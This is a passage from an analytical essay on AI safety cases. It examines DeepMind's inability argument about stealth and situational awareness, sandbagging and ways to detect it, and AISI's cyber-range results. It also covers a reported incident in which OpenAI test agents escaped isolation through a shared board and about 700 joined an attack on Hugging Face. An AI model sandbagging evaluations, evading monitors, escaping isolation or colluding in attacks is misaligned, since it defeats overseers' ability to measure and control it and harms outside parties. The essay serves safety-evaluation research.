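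The reviewers also had trouble with the top event in DeepMind's diagram, which is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". This covers more than scheming. The reviewers took the breadth to be deliberate, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The safety case also did not define severe harm. Shah and colleagues had left the threshold to society, saying only that harms that happen regularly, such as fatal car crashes, fall below it. The reviewers set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident.

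### Does severe harm need stealth?

An inability argument can fail because the harm can occur without the capability the model is said to lack, or because the model has that capability after all. Better testing can fix only the second problem, so the evidence that the harm requires the capability needs to be checked separately.

DeepMind's case for the stealth premise rests partly on the claim that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. It labels the evidence for this claim "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph saying that companies' oversight of their staff has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company. From this, DeepMind inferred that an AI under similar oversight would need top human-level stealth.

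The reviewers call this an intuitive analogy. It works only if ordinary oversight has prevented severe harm by insiders, if companies will watch AIs at least as closely as they watch people, and if AIs resemble people in the ways that matter for oversight. DeepMind's own list of defeaters casts doubt on the last two conditions. An AI may act faster than a person, have more opportunities to do harm, or have a narrow skill that its overseers can't follow. A company may also save money by watching it less.

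The reviewers offer two counter-examples to the claim about people. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines and, by the reviewers' account, cost $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases, a change went through a privileged channel and the ordinary checks failed, without anyone needing to act covertly.

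The CrowdStrike case seems to refute the claim that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so it supports the point only by analogy. But both cases were accidents, so nobody had any intent to hide. Someone doing the same thing deliberately would have to know which change would be harmful and make it look like an honest mistake. That takes some stealth, though probably not the top human level, and DeepMind's premise holds only if the top level is necessary.

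DeepMind could reply that scheming is covert by definition, so harm *by scheming* must require at least some stealth. This is right, and it is the best defence of the premise, but it has two limitations. It restricts the top event to harm by scheming, which leaves out harm from accidents and from a misaligned model that acts openly. The tests also can't rule out "some stealth", because a model that lacks top human-level stealth may still have enough to cause harm by scheming.

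### Does it need awareness?

DeepMind labels its evidence for the awareness premise "expert consensus" and cites two works. One, by Ajeya Cotra, describes a model that learns misaligned goals in training and deceives its overseers by reasoning about its circumstances. The reviewers agree that it supports the claim that deliberate scheming requires some awareness, but they find nothing in it about how much is required. The other, by Richard Ngo and colleagues, explains why awareness makes deception easier, but also discusses failures that don't require awareness, such as reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted.

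DeepMind cites other works to show that views differ on the level of awareness needed, but these works mostly measure awareness. They report that it is real and seems to increase with model size, but do not say at what level it becomes dangerous. The reviewers conclude that the literature supports at most the weaker claim that awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

If the top event is scheming, the awareness premise still looks better supported than the stealth premise. A model can hardly hide its aims from overseers without some understanding that it has overseers. But it could get that understanding without working it out for itself.

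### What the deployment supplies

Companies usually deploy a language model together with standing instructions, memory, tools, permissions, monitoring software, and people who assign and check the work. The reviewers divided such a system into eleven components and said that DeepMind's tests mainly examine one of them, the language model.

The other components can supply awareness that the model lacks. The reviewers mention standing instructions, retrieved documents, tool output, web access, and memories accumulated over many sessions. Suppose the company with the mail agent puts the names of its administrators and the address of its database in the agent's standing instructions. A test of the bare model would correctly show that it lacks this information, but the deployed agent has it from the first message. The deployment can also make some awareness unnecessary, since an agent that starts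 with a privileged account doesn't have to find out who could grant it access.

To represent this, split A into A1, "the model can work out its situation for itself", and A2, "the deployment tells it what it needs to know". Then

T = S · (A1 + A2),

and the minimal path sets are {S} and {A1, A2}. Awareness is still necessary, in the sense that the deployed system needs it from somewhere. But a test that shows only that A1 is absent leaves {S, A2} as a complete route.

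Whether this is a false premise or a false finding depends on the wording. If the premise is that the *model* needs awareness of its own, it is false, because the deployment can provide a substitute. If the premise is that the *deployed system* needs awareness, it still holds, but the tests haven't shown that the system lacks awareness. An analyst who finds that the model lacks awareness and assumes that the deployed system needs it could easily miss the problem, since each statement would be true by itself.

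The company can check for A2 fairly easily by reading the agent's instructions and listing what its tools and memory can reveal. It can also test the whole system rather than the model alone, as the reviewers recommend. The result would hold only for that system, so the company would have reason to test again if it added a tool or extended the memory.

### What the tests support

DeepMind used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The reviewers asked of each claim whether the results would be more expected if it were true than if it were false. They gave verbal ratings because any numbers would have been highly subjective:

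| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming needs | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than humans on the stealth tasks | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth in deployment | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro fails the awareness tasks | Moderate |
| A model that fails the awareness tasks lacks basic awareness | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks sufficient awareness in deployment | Weak |

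DeepMind's argument rests mostly on two of the stealth tests. In one, the model had to carry out a forbidden action and conceal the evidence, and in the other it had to get disallowed content past a monitor. A model with top human-level stealth should have done much better on both. A third test, of long-term strategic rule-breaking, is harder to interpret because a model could also fail it through poor planning. The reviewers think the second and third tests measure persuasion or weak oversight as much as stealth, and count them as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. DeepMind advised caution about the human results, which were noisy and came from few people.

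The reviewers count the eleven awareness tests as about three distinct tests, because in nine of them the model has to notice that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The other two involve a broken tool and information in logs. Nearly all the tests take place within a single session on a Linux machine, so they can't detect awareness that builds up over time. A model that understands its situation well could also fail them because it gives up too soon or handles tools badly.

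These failures still show that the model did not reliably discover and exploit hidden constraints, which is one thing a schemer would probably have to do. The reviewers accept this, but they object to concluding from the failures that the model lacks the capability in deployment.

### A test that misses one time in five

Suppose a test misses a capability in 20% of the models that have it and never reports it in a model that lacks it. These figures are invented, and no one knows the miss rate of DeepMind's tests. Before testing a model, an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that it has the capability. The model then fails the test.

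Out of 1,000 such models, 500 have the capability and 500 don't. The test misses it in 100 of the first 500, and all of the other 500 fail, so 600 models fail in total. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model that failed has the capability is

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.1 / 0.6 = 0.167.

When a model fails a test that is 80% reliable, the chance that it still has the capability is not fixed at 20%, but depends on how likely the analyst thought the capability was before the test. An analyst who began at 10% should end at about 2%, and one who began at 90% should end at about 64%. The same failed test therefore gives less reassurance every year if each new model is more likely than the last to have the capability.

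More tests help if their errors are independent. Three independent tests would all miss the capability in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of capable models, so if all three find nothing, an even chance that the model has the capability falls to about 0.8%. With eleven independent tests, it falls to about one in 50 million. DeepMind's eleven awareness tests are therefore much weaker evidence if their errors overlap so much that they amount to only three independent tests.

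DeepMind's argument also benefits from its two-member cut set. If S and A each have a 16.7% chance of being present after testing, the chance that both are is at most 16.7%, and about 2.8% if they are independent. But that calculation takes the necessity premise for granted. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model could cause severe harm without either capability. Then the chance that it could cause severe harm may be as high as

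0.1 + 0.9 × 0.028 = 0.125.

Perfect tests would lower this only to 0.1, because most of the doubt in this example comes from the premise. A developer would therefore do better to look for routes that need neither capability than to refine the tests.

### Underperformance on purpose

A model that realizes it is being tested may do badly on purpose, perhaps to avoid further training or tighter restrictions. Researchers call this sandbagging. Assigning the test a 20% miss rate ignores this possibility, because it assumes that the model does not cause the test's errors.

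This breaks two assumptions of the usual error model, that the miss rate is fixed and that errors are independent. Models with more situational awareness are better at recognizing tests, so a test of situational awareness may work less well the more of it a model has. And if a model decides to hide a capability, it will try to fail every test of it, so more tests of the same kind add almost no information.

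For illustration, suppose a capable model has an even chance of deliberately failing everything, and otherwise each test misses the capability 20% of the time as before. The model then fails all three tests with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.504, compared with 0.008 for a model that always does its best. The table shows how this affects the final probability:

| Chance of the capability before testing | After one failed test, with honest effort | After three, with honest effort | After three, with possible sandbagging |
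|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2% | 0.09% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 16.7% | 0.8% | 33.5% |
| 90% | 64.3% | 6.7% | 81.9% |

No number of further tests would bring the middle row below one third. If a capable model were certain to underperform, the analyst would learn nothing from the failed tests, because both kinds of model would fail every time.

An inability argument is supposed to hold even if the model is misaligned, so the developer can't defend it by saying there is no reason to think the model would sandbag. The reviewers similarly object that DeepMind lists sandbagging as a limitation but then uses the results in the safety case as if it had been ruled out. This makes the awareness finding partly circular, because a model's failure shows a lack of awareness only if the model wasn't aware enough to fail deliberately. The stealth finding has the same weakness because it also depends on A being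 absent.

The reviewers present no evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro deliberately underperformed. They also slightly overstate how easily a model could do so when they say that even modest strategic awareness would be enough. Failing convincingly on many different tasks probably takes more than that, and a model with very little awareness would be unaware that it had anything to hide. The problem is most serious for models with greater strategic awareness, which are also the ones for which a negative finding would matter most.

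Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, describe three ways to check for sandbagging. Testers can vary the setting and the signs that the model is being watched, and see whether its performance jumps. They can add noise to the model's parameters, which should gradually degrade a model that lacks the ability but often improves a sandbagging model at first, because the noise disrupts the pretence before the skill. Or they can sample the model's answers in ways that make it hard to underperform consistently. In the calculation above, each check lowers the chance that a capable model fails every test. Dassanayake and colleagues caution that none of these checks yet gives complete assurance.

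### Direct and indirect arguments

Dassanayake and colleagues consider a different threat, in which a misaligned AI manipulates a company's employees into weakening its safeguards. They distinguish *direct* inability arguments, based on the model failing when testers have it try the whole harmful task in a realistic setting, from *indirect* ones, based on the model lacking some ability the task requires. The abilities they list for manipulation are situational awareness, strategic planning and theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what other people believe and want.

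Dassanayake and colleagues recommend direct arguments where possible, supplemented by indirect ones. Both kinds depend on good tests, but an indirect argument also assumes that the list of abilities covers every mechanism the model might use. In fault-tree terms, a direct test checks for the top event, or for something as close to it as testers can safely get, so it can detect a route that is missing from the tree. DeepMind's argument is indirect, and the weakness Dassanayake and colleagues have in mind is the thin evidence for its necessity premise.

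They also point out that abilities can compensate for each other. A model with an excellent theory of mind and poor planning might still manipulate someone in a short conversation. If so, no fixed level of planning is necessary for manipulation, and a planning score below some threshold may not rule it out. They suggest setting thresholds low enough to allow for this and for improvements after deployment, such as new tools or extra training.

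Direct arguments require extensive testing. Dassanayake and colleagues give, as an example of a suitable standard, 99% confidence that a model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. Even if the model never succeeds, meeting that standard takes about 4,600 independent attempts per task, because a model that succeeded 0.1% of the time would have about a 1% chance of failing them all. Realistic tests of manipulation also need human participants. When Dassanayake and colleagues wrote in July 2025, no one had tested a model's ability to manipulate people in pursuit of a misaligned goal such as disabling oversight.

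For the worst harms, no one can run the whole task, and even a close imitation may leave out something important, so developers will keep using indirect arguments for some threats. These arguments can also explain why a model fails, which helps in judging whether the next model will fail too. But it is hard to see how a developer could rely on an indirect argument alone without much better evidence for the necessity premise than DeepMind offered.

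### Reusing the argument elsewhere

In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried to reuse DeepMind's argument for a customer in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. The customer is an imaginary company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write some of the software. DeepMind's argument is one of three legs of RobotCorp's safety case, and the other two are physical limits on the robots and checks on the code. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues expect a future version of the case to drop DeepMind's argument.

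One reason is that RobotCorp can't accept a single death or a loss above $10 million, whereas the external reviewers took DeepMind's "severe harm" to start at $1 billion. A capability necessary for a billion-dollar disaster may not be necessary for a harm a hundred times smaller. RobotCorp's top event is therefore different, and the company would need a new argument that stealth and awareness are necessary for it.

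DeepMind's premise also depends on oversight. An AI needs top human-level stealth only if skilled people are watching it closely. Under weaker oversight less stealth might be enough, and with no oversight the AI would need none. Barrett and colleagues therefore say that DeepMind's inability case was arguably a control case, meaning one that relies on safeguards around the model instead of limits on its abilities. In Mackie's terms, DeepMind's oversight is part of the causal field. RobotCorp gets the model without that oversight, so the statement "this model lacks a capability that severe harm requires" may be true at DeepMind and false at RobotCorp, even though the model is the same.

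They also record that the findings about stealth and awareness both come from proxy tests and are not independent evaluations. If proxy tests tend to miss capabilities, both findings may be wrong together, and DeepMind gets less protection from needing only one of them to be right. The 2.8% figure above would then be too low, though the true figure could not exceed 16.7%.

Barrett and colleagues think inability arguments will probably stop being viable for the most capable systems. They cite the stealth and awareness that OpenAI's agents showed in the Hugging Face incident of 2026. The incident fits the warning from Shah and colleagues that such arguments might soon stop applying, though it doesn't show that DeepMind was wrong about Gemini 2.5 Pro, an earlier model from another company. Developers also have commercial reasons to improve awareness and stealth. The external reviewers note that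 an agent with more situational awareness can do more useful work without help, and that even stealth draws on planning and creativity, which customers want.

These three criticisms are not independent, because they come from overlapping groups. Barrett and Bloomfield worked on both the review and the RobotCorp study, and James Walpole on both the review and the manipulation framework. The critics don't reject all inability arguments. Barrett and colleagues write that a genuine inability argument, with no assumptions about oversight, would be very useful to companies that build on someone else's model. A developer might still be able to make such an argument for a sufficiently weak model.

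## A simulated 32-step network attack: prerequisites that come in degrees

DeepMind's argument depended on how much stealth and awareness Gemini 2.5 Pro had. An advanced model is unlikely to lack these abilities altogether, so a fault tree needs a threshold for each. Setting a threshold well requires data on how much of the ability is needed to cause the harm. Some such data exists in computer security, because testers can safely let a model attempt a whole attack on a simulated network.

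The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built one such network and called it "The Last Ones". It has about 20 machines and resembles a small company's network. A model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps in sequence to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Models are scored by the number of steps they complete, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones. Nobody defends the network, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms.

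### Results from 2026

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. The model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10 runs, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported 3 of 10. By then AISI had also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed 6 of 10.

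AISI next tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, and that DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In December 2026, AISI published results for a harder range, Zero Energy. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* describes it as having stronger security and no deliberately planted way through. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

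With ten runs per model, luck could explain some of the differences on The Last Ones. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished six runs and the older version finished three. If those nine successes were split at random between the two versions' runs, the newer version would get six or more about 18% of the time. The newer version also finished 3 of 10 runs on a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, and this is further evidence that it was better.

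### How a chain produces jumps

A run that must complete 32 steps is an AND gate with 32 inputs. If each step succeeds independently with the same probability p, the model finishes with probability p³².

| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3.4% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 60% |
| 99% | 72% |

Raising the success rate of each step by about two percentage points, from 96.3% to 98.4%, doubles the completion rate from 30% to 60%. The error rate per step falls by more than half, from 3.7% to 1.6%. But a tester who tried each step a few dozen times would have trouble telling the two success rates apart, and could easily miss the improvement.

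The steps don't seem to be equally hard. A model with a 96.3% chance of success at every step would complete about 18 steps on average, and its failed runs would stop after about 12. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps. Three of its ten runs completed all 32, so the other seven averaged about 18. Those failed runs got further than they would have if every step were equally hard, which could happen if the early steps were easy and a few later ones were hard.

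Opus 4.6 also departs from the formula, but its ten failures are weaker evidence. If every step were equally hard, a model that averages 16 steps should finish about 21% of its runs, and it would fail all ten runs about 9% of the time.

A few hard steps would produce jumps for a different reason. A model that can't do step 12 never finishes, however reliable it is elsewhere, and one new skill could let it complete many more steps. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cautions that such a stall doesn't show what the model lacks. It might not know how to do the step, or it might be unable to keep a long plan going. Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking abilities, addresses the same difficulty with its *CyScenarioBench* test. Models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*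 reports that average success on the test rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

Models can also retry a failed step. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of succeeding at each step, and the same chance on every retry. With no retries, it completes all 32 steps in about one run in 1,260. Allowing one retry per step raises its success rate per step to 96% and its chance of finishing to 27%, and allowing two raises its chance of finishing to 77%. A model with enough time can therefore make up for poor reliability, which makes it harder to say how much reliability the attack requires.

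### Necessity in kind and in degree

In *Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA)*, Dul (2016) offers a way to estimate such requirements from data. He developed it for research on organizations, where people often call something "necessary but not sufficient" and then test the claim with a correlation, which does not measure necessity.

The simplest claim is that a condition is necessary *in kind*: without X there is no Y. Dul's example is the 342 people who applied to a graduate programme in sociology at Berkeley in 2009. Of the 99 who scored below 620 on a standard mathematics test, one got in. Of the 243 who scored 620 or more, 34 did. A high score was far from sufficient, but it was very nearly necessary. (The exception got in because a member of the faculty vouched for the student's mathematical ability. In a fault tree, this would be a second route.)

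Necessity *in degree* is the claim that an outcome of level y requires a condition of at least level x. It amounts to a series of claims of necessity in kind, one for each level of the outcome. For The Last Ones, "the model finishes at least one run in ten" and "the model finishes at least six runs in ten" would be separate top events, and each could require a different minimum level of skill. Finding that a model's skill is between the two minimums rules out only the more severe top event.

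### The empty corner

A scatter plot can reveal necessity in degree. Each case is a point, with the condition X on the horizontal axis and the outcome Y on the vertical axis. If high Y requires high X, the upper-left corner is empty, because no case combines low X with high Y. The lower-right corner can be full, since a case with high X may fail for some other reason.

The ceiling line separates the empty corner from the rest. A regression line, by contrast, goes through the middle of the points and shows the average trend. Dul plots the sales ability of 108 representatives of a food manufacturer against four personality scores. Together the scores predict very little in a regression, and one of them, for attitude to learning, even has a slightly negative slope. Yet all four plots have an empty upper-left corner. The *bottleneck table* gives the minimum of each trait for a given level of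 sales ability, with every figure expressed as a percentage of the observed range:

| Sales ability | Ambition | Sociability | Interpersonal sensitivity | Learning approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | None | None | None | None |
| 60 | 17 | None | 3 | 1 |
| 80 | 42 | 48 | 27 | 35 |
| 100 | 67 | 98 | 51 | 68 |

If these minimums are real requirements, a salesperson has to meet all of them, and extra ambition can't make up for too little sociability.

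Dul recommends two ways to draw the ceiling. One is a staircase:

- Start at the lowest X and go up to the highest point there.
- Go right until you reach a case with a higher Y.
- Go up to that case, and repeat until you reach the highest X.

No case lies above the staircase. The other line is straight, fitted by ordinary regression through the staircase's upper-left corners, and usually has a few cases above it. Dul prefers the staircase for small data sets and for outcomes with only a few possible values.

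The effect size, d, is the empty area above the ceiling divided by the whole area in which cases could lie:

d = C / S.

The effect size is 0 when there is no empty corner and can be at most 1. Dul suggests calling an effect below 0.1 small, one from 0.1 to 0.3 medium, one from 0.3 to 0.5 large, and anything higher very large. He treats 0.1 as a reasonable cut-off for taking a condition seriously. The effect size depends a good deal on the choice of ceiling line. Dul draws eight different ceilings for one data set on individualism and innovation in 28 countries. The effect size is 0.42 with the staircase and 0.31 with the straight line he recommends, and the results from the other methods range from about 0.16 to 0.61.

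Almost any scatter plot has some empty space in the corner. To check whether chance could have produced it, researchers use a permutation test. They shuffle the Y values among the cases, recalculate d, and repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which d is at least as large as in the real data.

### Fuzzy-set necessity

Qualitative comparative analysis, which the sociologist Charles Ragin developed, handles degrees differently. In its fuzzy-set version, each case belongs to a set to a degree between 0 and 1. A model might belong to the set of skilled hackers to degree 0.7 and to the set of successful attackers to degree 0.3. X is perfectly consistent with being necessary for Y if no case belongs to Y more than it belongs to X. For less tidy data, the formula is

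consistency = Σ min(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σ yᵢ,

where xᵢ and yᵢ are case i's degrees of membership. A case with y = 0.5 and x = 0.4 adds 0.4 to the top and 0.5 to the bottom, so it lowers the result a little.

On a scatter plot, this amounts to using the diagonal, y = x, as a fixed ceiling, whereas Dul fits the ceiling to the data. Suppose an outcome of 0.5 needs a condition of only 0.04, as with sales ability and ambition. The fuzzy-set method counts the cases above the diagonal as evidence against necessity, while Dul reports that a low level of the condition is necessary. His method therefore tends to find more necessary conditions. The consistency formula also gives only a single result for the condition, not the amount of it that each level of the outcome needs.

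A condition can be consistent with necessity and still be trivial. For example, every model that attempts The Last Ones can read English, whether or not it finishes. Fuzzy-set researchers detect this with *coverage*, which divides the numerator of consistency by Σ xᵢ. Coverage is low when nearly every case has the condition but few have the outcome. Dul objects to using coverage to rank necessary conditions, because conditions that are closer to sufficient score higher.

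### Eight models

This example applies both methods to AI. X is the share of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks that a model passes. Each task tests one skill by itself. Y is how many of ten runs of The Last Ones the model finishes. The pass rates for the three real models come from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The other five models are invented, so the results illustrate the method and are not evidence about hacking.

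| Model | Expert tasks passed | Runs finished, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented 1 | 20% | 0 |
| Invented 2 | 40% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 0 |
| Invented 3 | 60% | 1 |
| Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 3 |
| Invented 4 | 80% | 6 |
| Invented 5 | 90% | 5 |

The staircase stays at 0 until a pass rate of 60%, where it rises to 1. It rises to 3 at 68.6% and to 6 at 80%, and stays there. The area above it has three parts:

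- from 20% to 60%, a width of 40 and a height of 6, or 240
- from 60% to 68.6%, a width of 8.6 and a height of 5, or 43
- from 68.6% to 80%, a width of 11.4 and a height of 3, or 34.2.

These add up to 317.2. Cases could lie anywhere between pass rates of 20% and 90% and between 0 and 6 finished runs, an area of 70 × 6 = 420. So d = 317.2 / 420 = 0.76, a very large effect. The minimums are:

| Runs finished, of 10 | Lowest pass rate needed |
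|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 or 3 | 68.6% |
| 4 to 6 | 80% |

These eight results can be assigned to the eight pass rates in 3,360 distinct ways, and only three leave an empty area this large. The p-value is therefore about 0.0009.

For the fuzzy-set version, we divide each model's pass rate by 100 to get x and its number of finished runs by 10 to get y. No model's y exceeds its x, so consistency is 1, the maximum. Coverage is only 0.37 because x exceeds y for most of the models.

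It could be wrong to conclude that a model with a pass rate below 60% on single tasks can't finish the range, for several reasons that wouldn't show up in the effect size or the p-value. The conclusion would be very useful if it held, because single tasks take fewer resources to run than a 32-step attack.

### One new model

Suppose a ninth model passes only 45% of the expert tasks but plans well, recovers from its mistakes and finishes five runs out of ten. The minimum pass rate falls from 60% to 45% for finishing at least one run, and from 80% to 45% for finishing five. The effect size drops to 0.44, which still counts as large, and fuzzy-set consistency drops only to 0.98. Someone who looked only at the effect size and consistency would still call the skill necessary, although the threshold that mattered for safety no longer holds.

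*Chapter 4 Data analysis*, from an online book about the method, calls a case an outlier if removing it would greatly change the effect size. The ninth model would qualify. *Must-have, or maybe not?* (Becker, Richter and colleagues, 2026) proposes an extension that examines how sensitive the effect size is. For yes-or-no conditions, Dul suggests tolerating exceptions in up to 5% of cases, a figure he admits is arbitrary. Tolerating exceptions may be reasonable when advising graduate applicants, but an analyst trying to rule out a serious attack can't discard the one model that carried it out, unless the result was a mistake.

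AISI reports finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so testers should check how a model got a surprisingly high score. Scores that are too low are harder to notice. A model that finishes 10% of its runs on average has a 35% chance of finishing none of ten, so some of the zeros in the table could belong to models that can finish.

The ceiling also covers only existing models. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt. This result didn't necessarily break any ceiling line, because a model that is better at everything moves right on the plot as well as up. But before the test, the top of the plot was empty only because nobody had tested a model that good.

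### Scores that rise together

Dul warns that an empty corner can appear without any causal connection. In the Oldenburg region of Germany, years with few nesting storks never had many human births. The effect size is 0.73, almost the same as in the eight-model example. Dul suggests that as more people settled in the region, they built more high places where storks like to nest and also had more children. X can look necessary for Y if some third factor is sufficient for X and necessary for Y.

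AI progress could easily be such a factor. Suppose eight models are released in sequence, each better than the last at both chess puzzles and network attacks. Ranking them from 1 to 8 on both gives a staircase with an effect size of 28/49, or 0.57. No other ordering of the attack scores would leave such a large corner empty, so the p-value is 1 in 40,320. By these numbers, skill at chess puzzles would count as a necessary condition for hacking a company, even though it is only a marker, like the Manchester hooters.

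The permutation test can't detect this because it tests the data against the assumption that X and Y are unrelated, and two scores that both rise with time are related. Shuffling the results also treats the models as interchangeable, though many build on a predecessor.

In published comments from 2017 and 2019, Sorjonen and colleagues made a related criticism. They objected that the method doesn't protect researchers from false positives, and that its significance test is powerful but doesn't test necessity. Dul, van der Laan and colleagues reply that the method does protect against false positives, as statisticians define them, and that no test of a null hypothesis can be expected to test the research hypothesis itself. The reply is statistically fair, but it means that the case for necessity has to come from somewhere else, usually a theory of how a lack of X would prevent Y.

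Thiem published a broader critique in 2021 and concluded that the method is flawed. Dul, Vis and Goertz (2021), in *Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA) Does Exactly What It Should Do*, answer that Thiem misunderstood the method's aims and misapplied it. ERIM's *Publications about misinterpretations and critique on NCA*, a page from a research institute at Dul's university, claims that in simulations the method, correctly interpreted, rarely misses a necessary condition or reports a false one. However, *Chapter 6 NCA's statistics* acknowledges that such simulations depend on an assumed data distribution. A simulation that draws every case independently would give little reassurance about applying the method to a series of AI models.

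Testing more models of the usual kind won't help much either. Dul points out that the efficient way to test whether a condition is necessary is to check whether any successes lacked it. Failures can't refute a claim of necessity. GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.6 on AISI's single tasks but gets only as far as Opus 4.5 on the range, so its result suggests that skill at single tasks isn't sufficient but leaves open whether it is necessary. The informative cases are the models that finish, which on The Last Ones include GPT-5.5 and two versions of Mythos Preview. These were all among the strongest general models of their time, so almost any ability they share will look necessary.

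An experiment would be better evidence. Dul describes one in which researchers take cases that have the condition, remove it from a random half, and see whether the outcome disappears. Testers can do this far more easily with an AI agent, for example by removing the mail agent's password, than researchers could with the storks in Germany. Removing a skill from inside a model is harder, because the training that removes it may damage other skills. Testers could also look for unusual models, such as a small new one with good planning skills but little security knowledge, and give it every chance to succeed.

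### A threshold depends on the test

Even a real minimum holds only for the conditions under which it was measured, including how much text a model may process and produce during a task. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens (word fragments) on The Last Ones, and finds that recent models would probably still improve with more. To measure long-term trends, it limits single tasks to 2.5 million tokens, which it says understates what models can do. GPT-5.5 had trouble with one of the six longest tasks under that limit but solved it on every attempt without the limit. An analyst who estimated the minimum pass rate with a generous limit and then tested a new model with a strict one might mistakenly place the model below the minimum.

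Unequal token limits can also create an empty corner. AISI ran two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, on The Last Ones with only 10 million tokens, a tenth of what Mythos Preview received. Its chart shows progress at each level of token use, so the models can be compared fairly. But a scatter plot of only the final scores would make the weaker models look less capable of finishing than they may be, and the minimum capability needed to finish would look higher.

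AISI uses simple software around the model, and better tools might let a model with the same pass rate finish more runs. A skilled human partner could do the same by taking over at the hard steps. In Zero Energy, an error gave both successful models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so a minimum skill level estimated from those runs might be too low for an attacker who starts outside the network.

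Pass rates have no natural unit, either. *The Bare Necessities of NCA* makes this criticism of the method's use in psychology, where a test score stands in for a trait that nobody can measure directly. Replacing the pass rates in the example with ranks from 1 to 8 lowers the effect size from 0.76 to 0.69, although the order of the models stays the same. Adding easy tasks to the test would raise every pass rate and shift every minimum. Mythos Preview passed 73% of expert-level tasks in AISI's first report on it and 68.6% in the figures published with GPT-5.5's, so a rule that treated models below 70% as safe would have counted it as safe only on the second figure.

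The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI describing its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that its tests may understate the models' abilities. Understated results on the range are dangerous for an analyst who wants to rule out an attack, because they make the minimum skill an attack requires look higher than it is. To avoid this, testers would have to give weak models ample time and the best available tools, then set the threshold below the weakest model that succeeds.

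## The Hugging Face incident: prerequisites that share a cause

A minimum skill level measured on single agents is weak evidence about agents that can help each other. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tasks and meant to keep them isolated. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after six days of work at OpenAI's offices for METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study risks from AI.

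Suppose an analyst had drawn a fault tree for "at least 100 agents attack an outside company" before the incident. The top gate would be a k-of-N gate, with k = 100 and one input for each agent. The probability of the top event would depend almost entirely on whether the agents' decisions were independent.

### What independence predicts

Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1% chance of joining an attack, independently of the rest. The expected number is 1,200 × 0.01 = 12, and the standard deviation is

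√(1,200 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.4.

The number that join would nearly always be between 2 and 22. The chance of 100 or more is below one in 10⁵⁰, and 700 is 200 standard deviations above the average.

The 1% is invented, though, and the calculation rules out only the combination of a 1% chance and independent decisions. If each agent had a 58% chance of joining, we should expect 700 to join even if they all decided independently.

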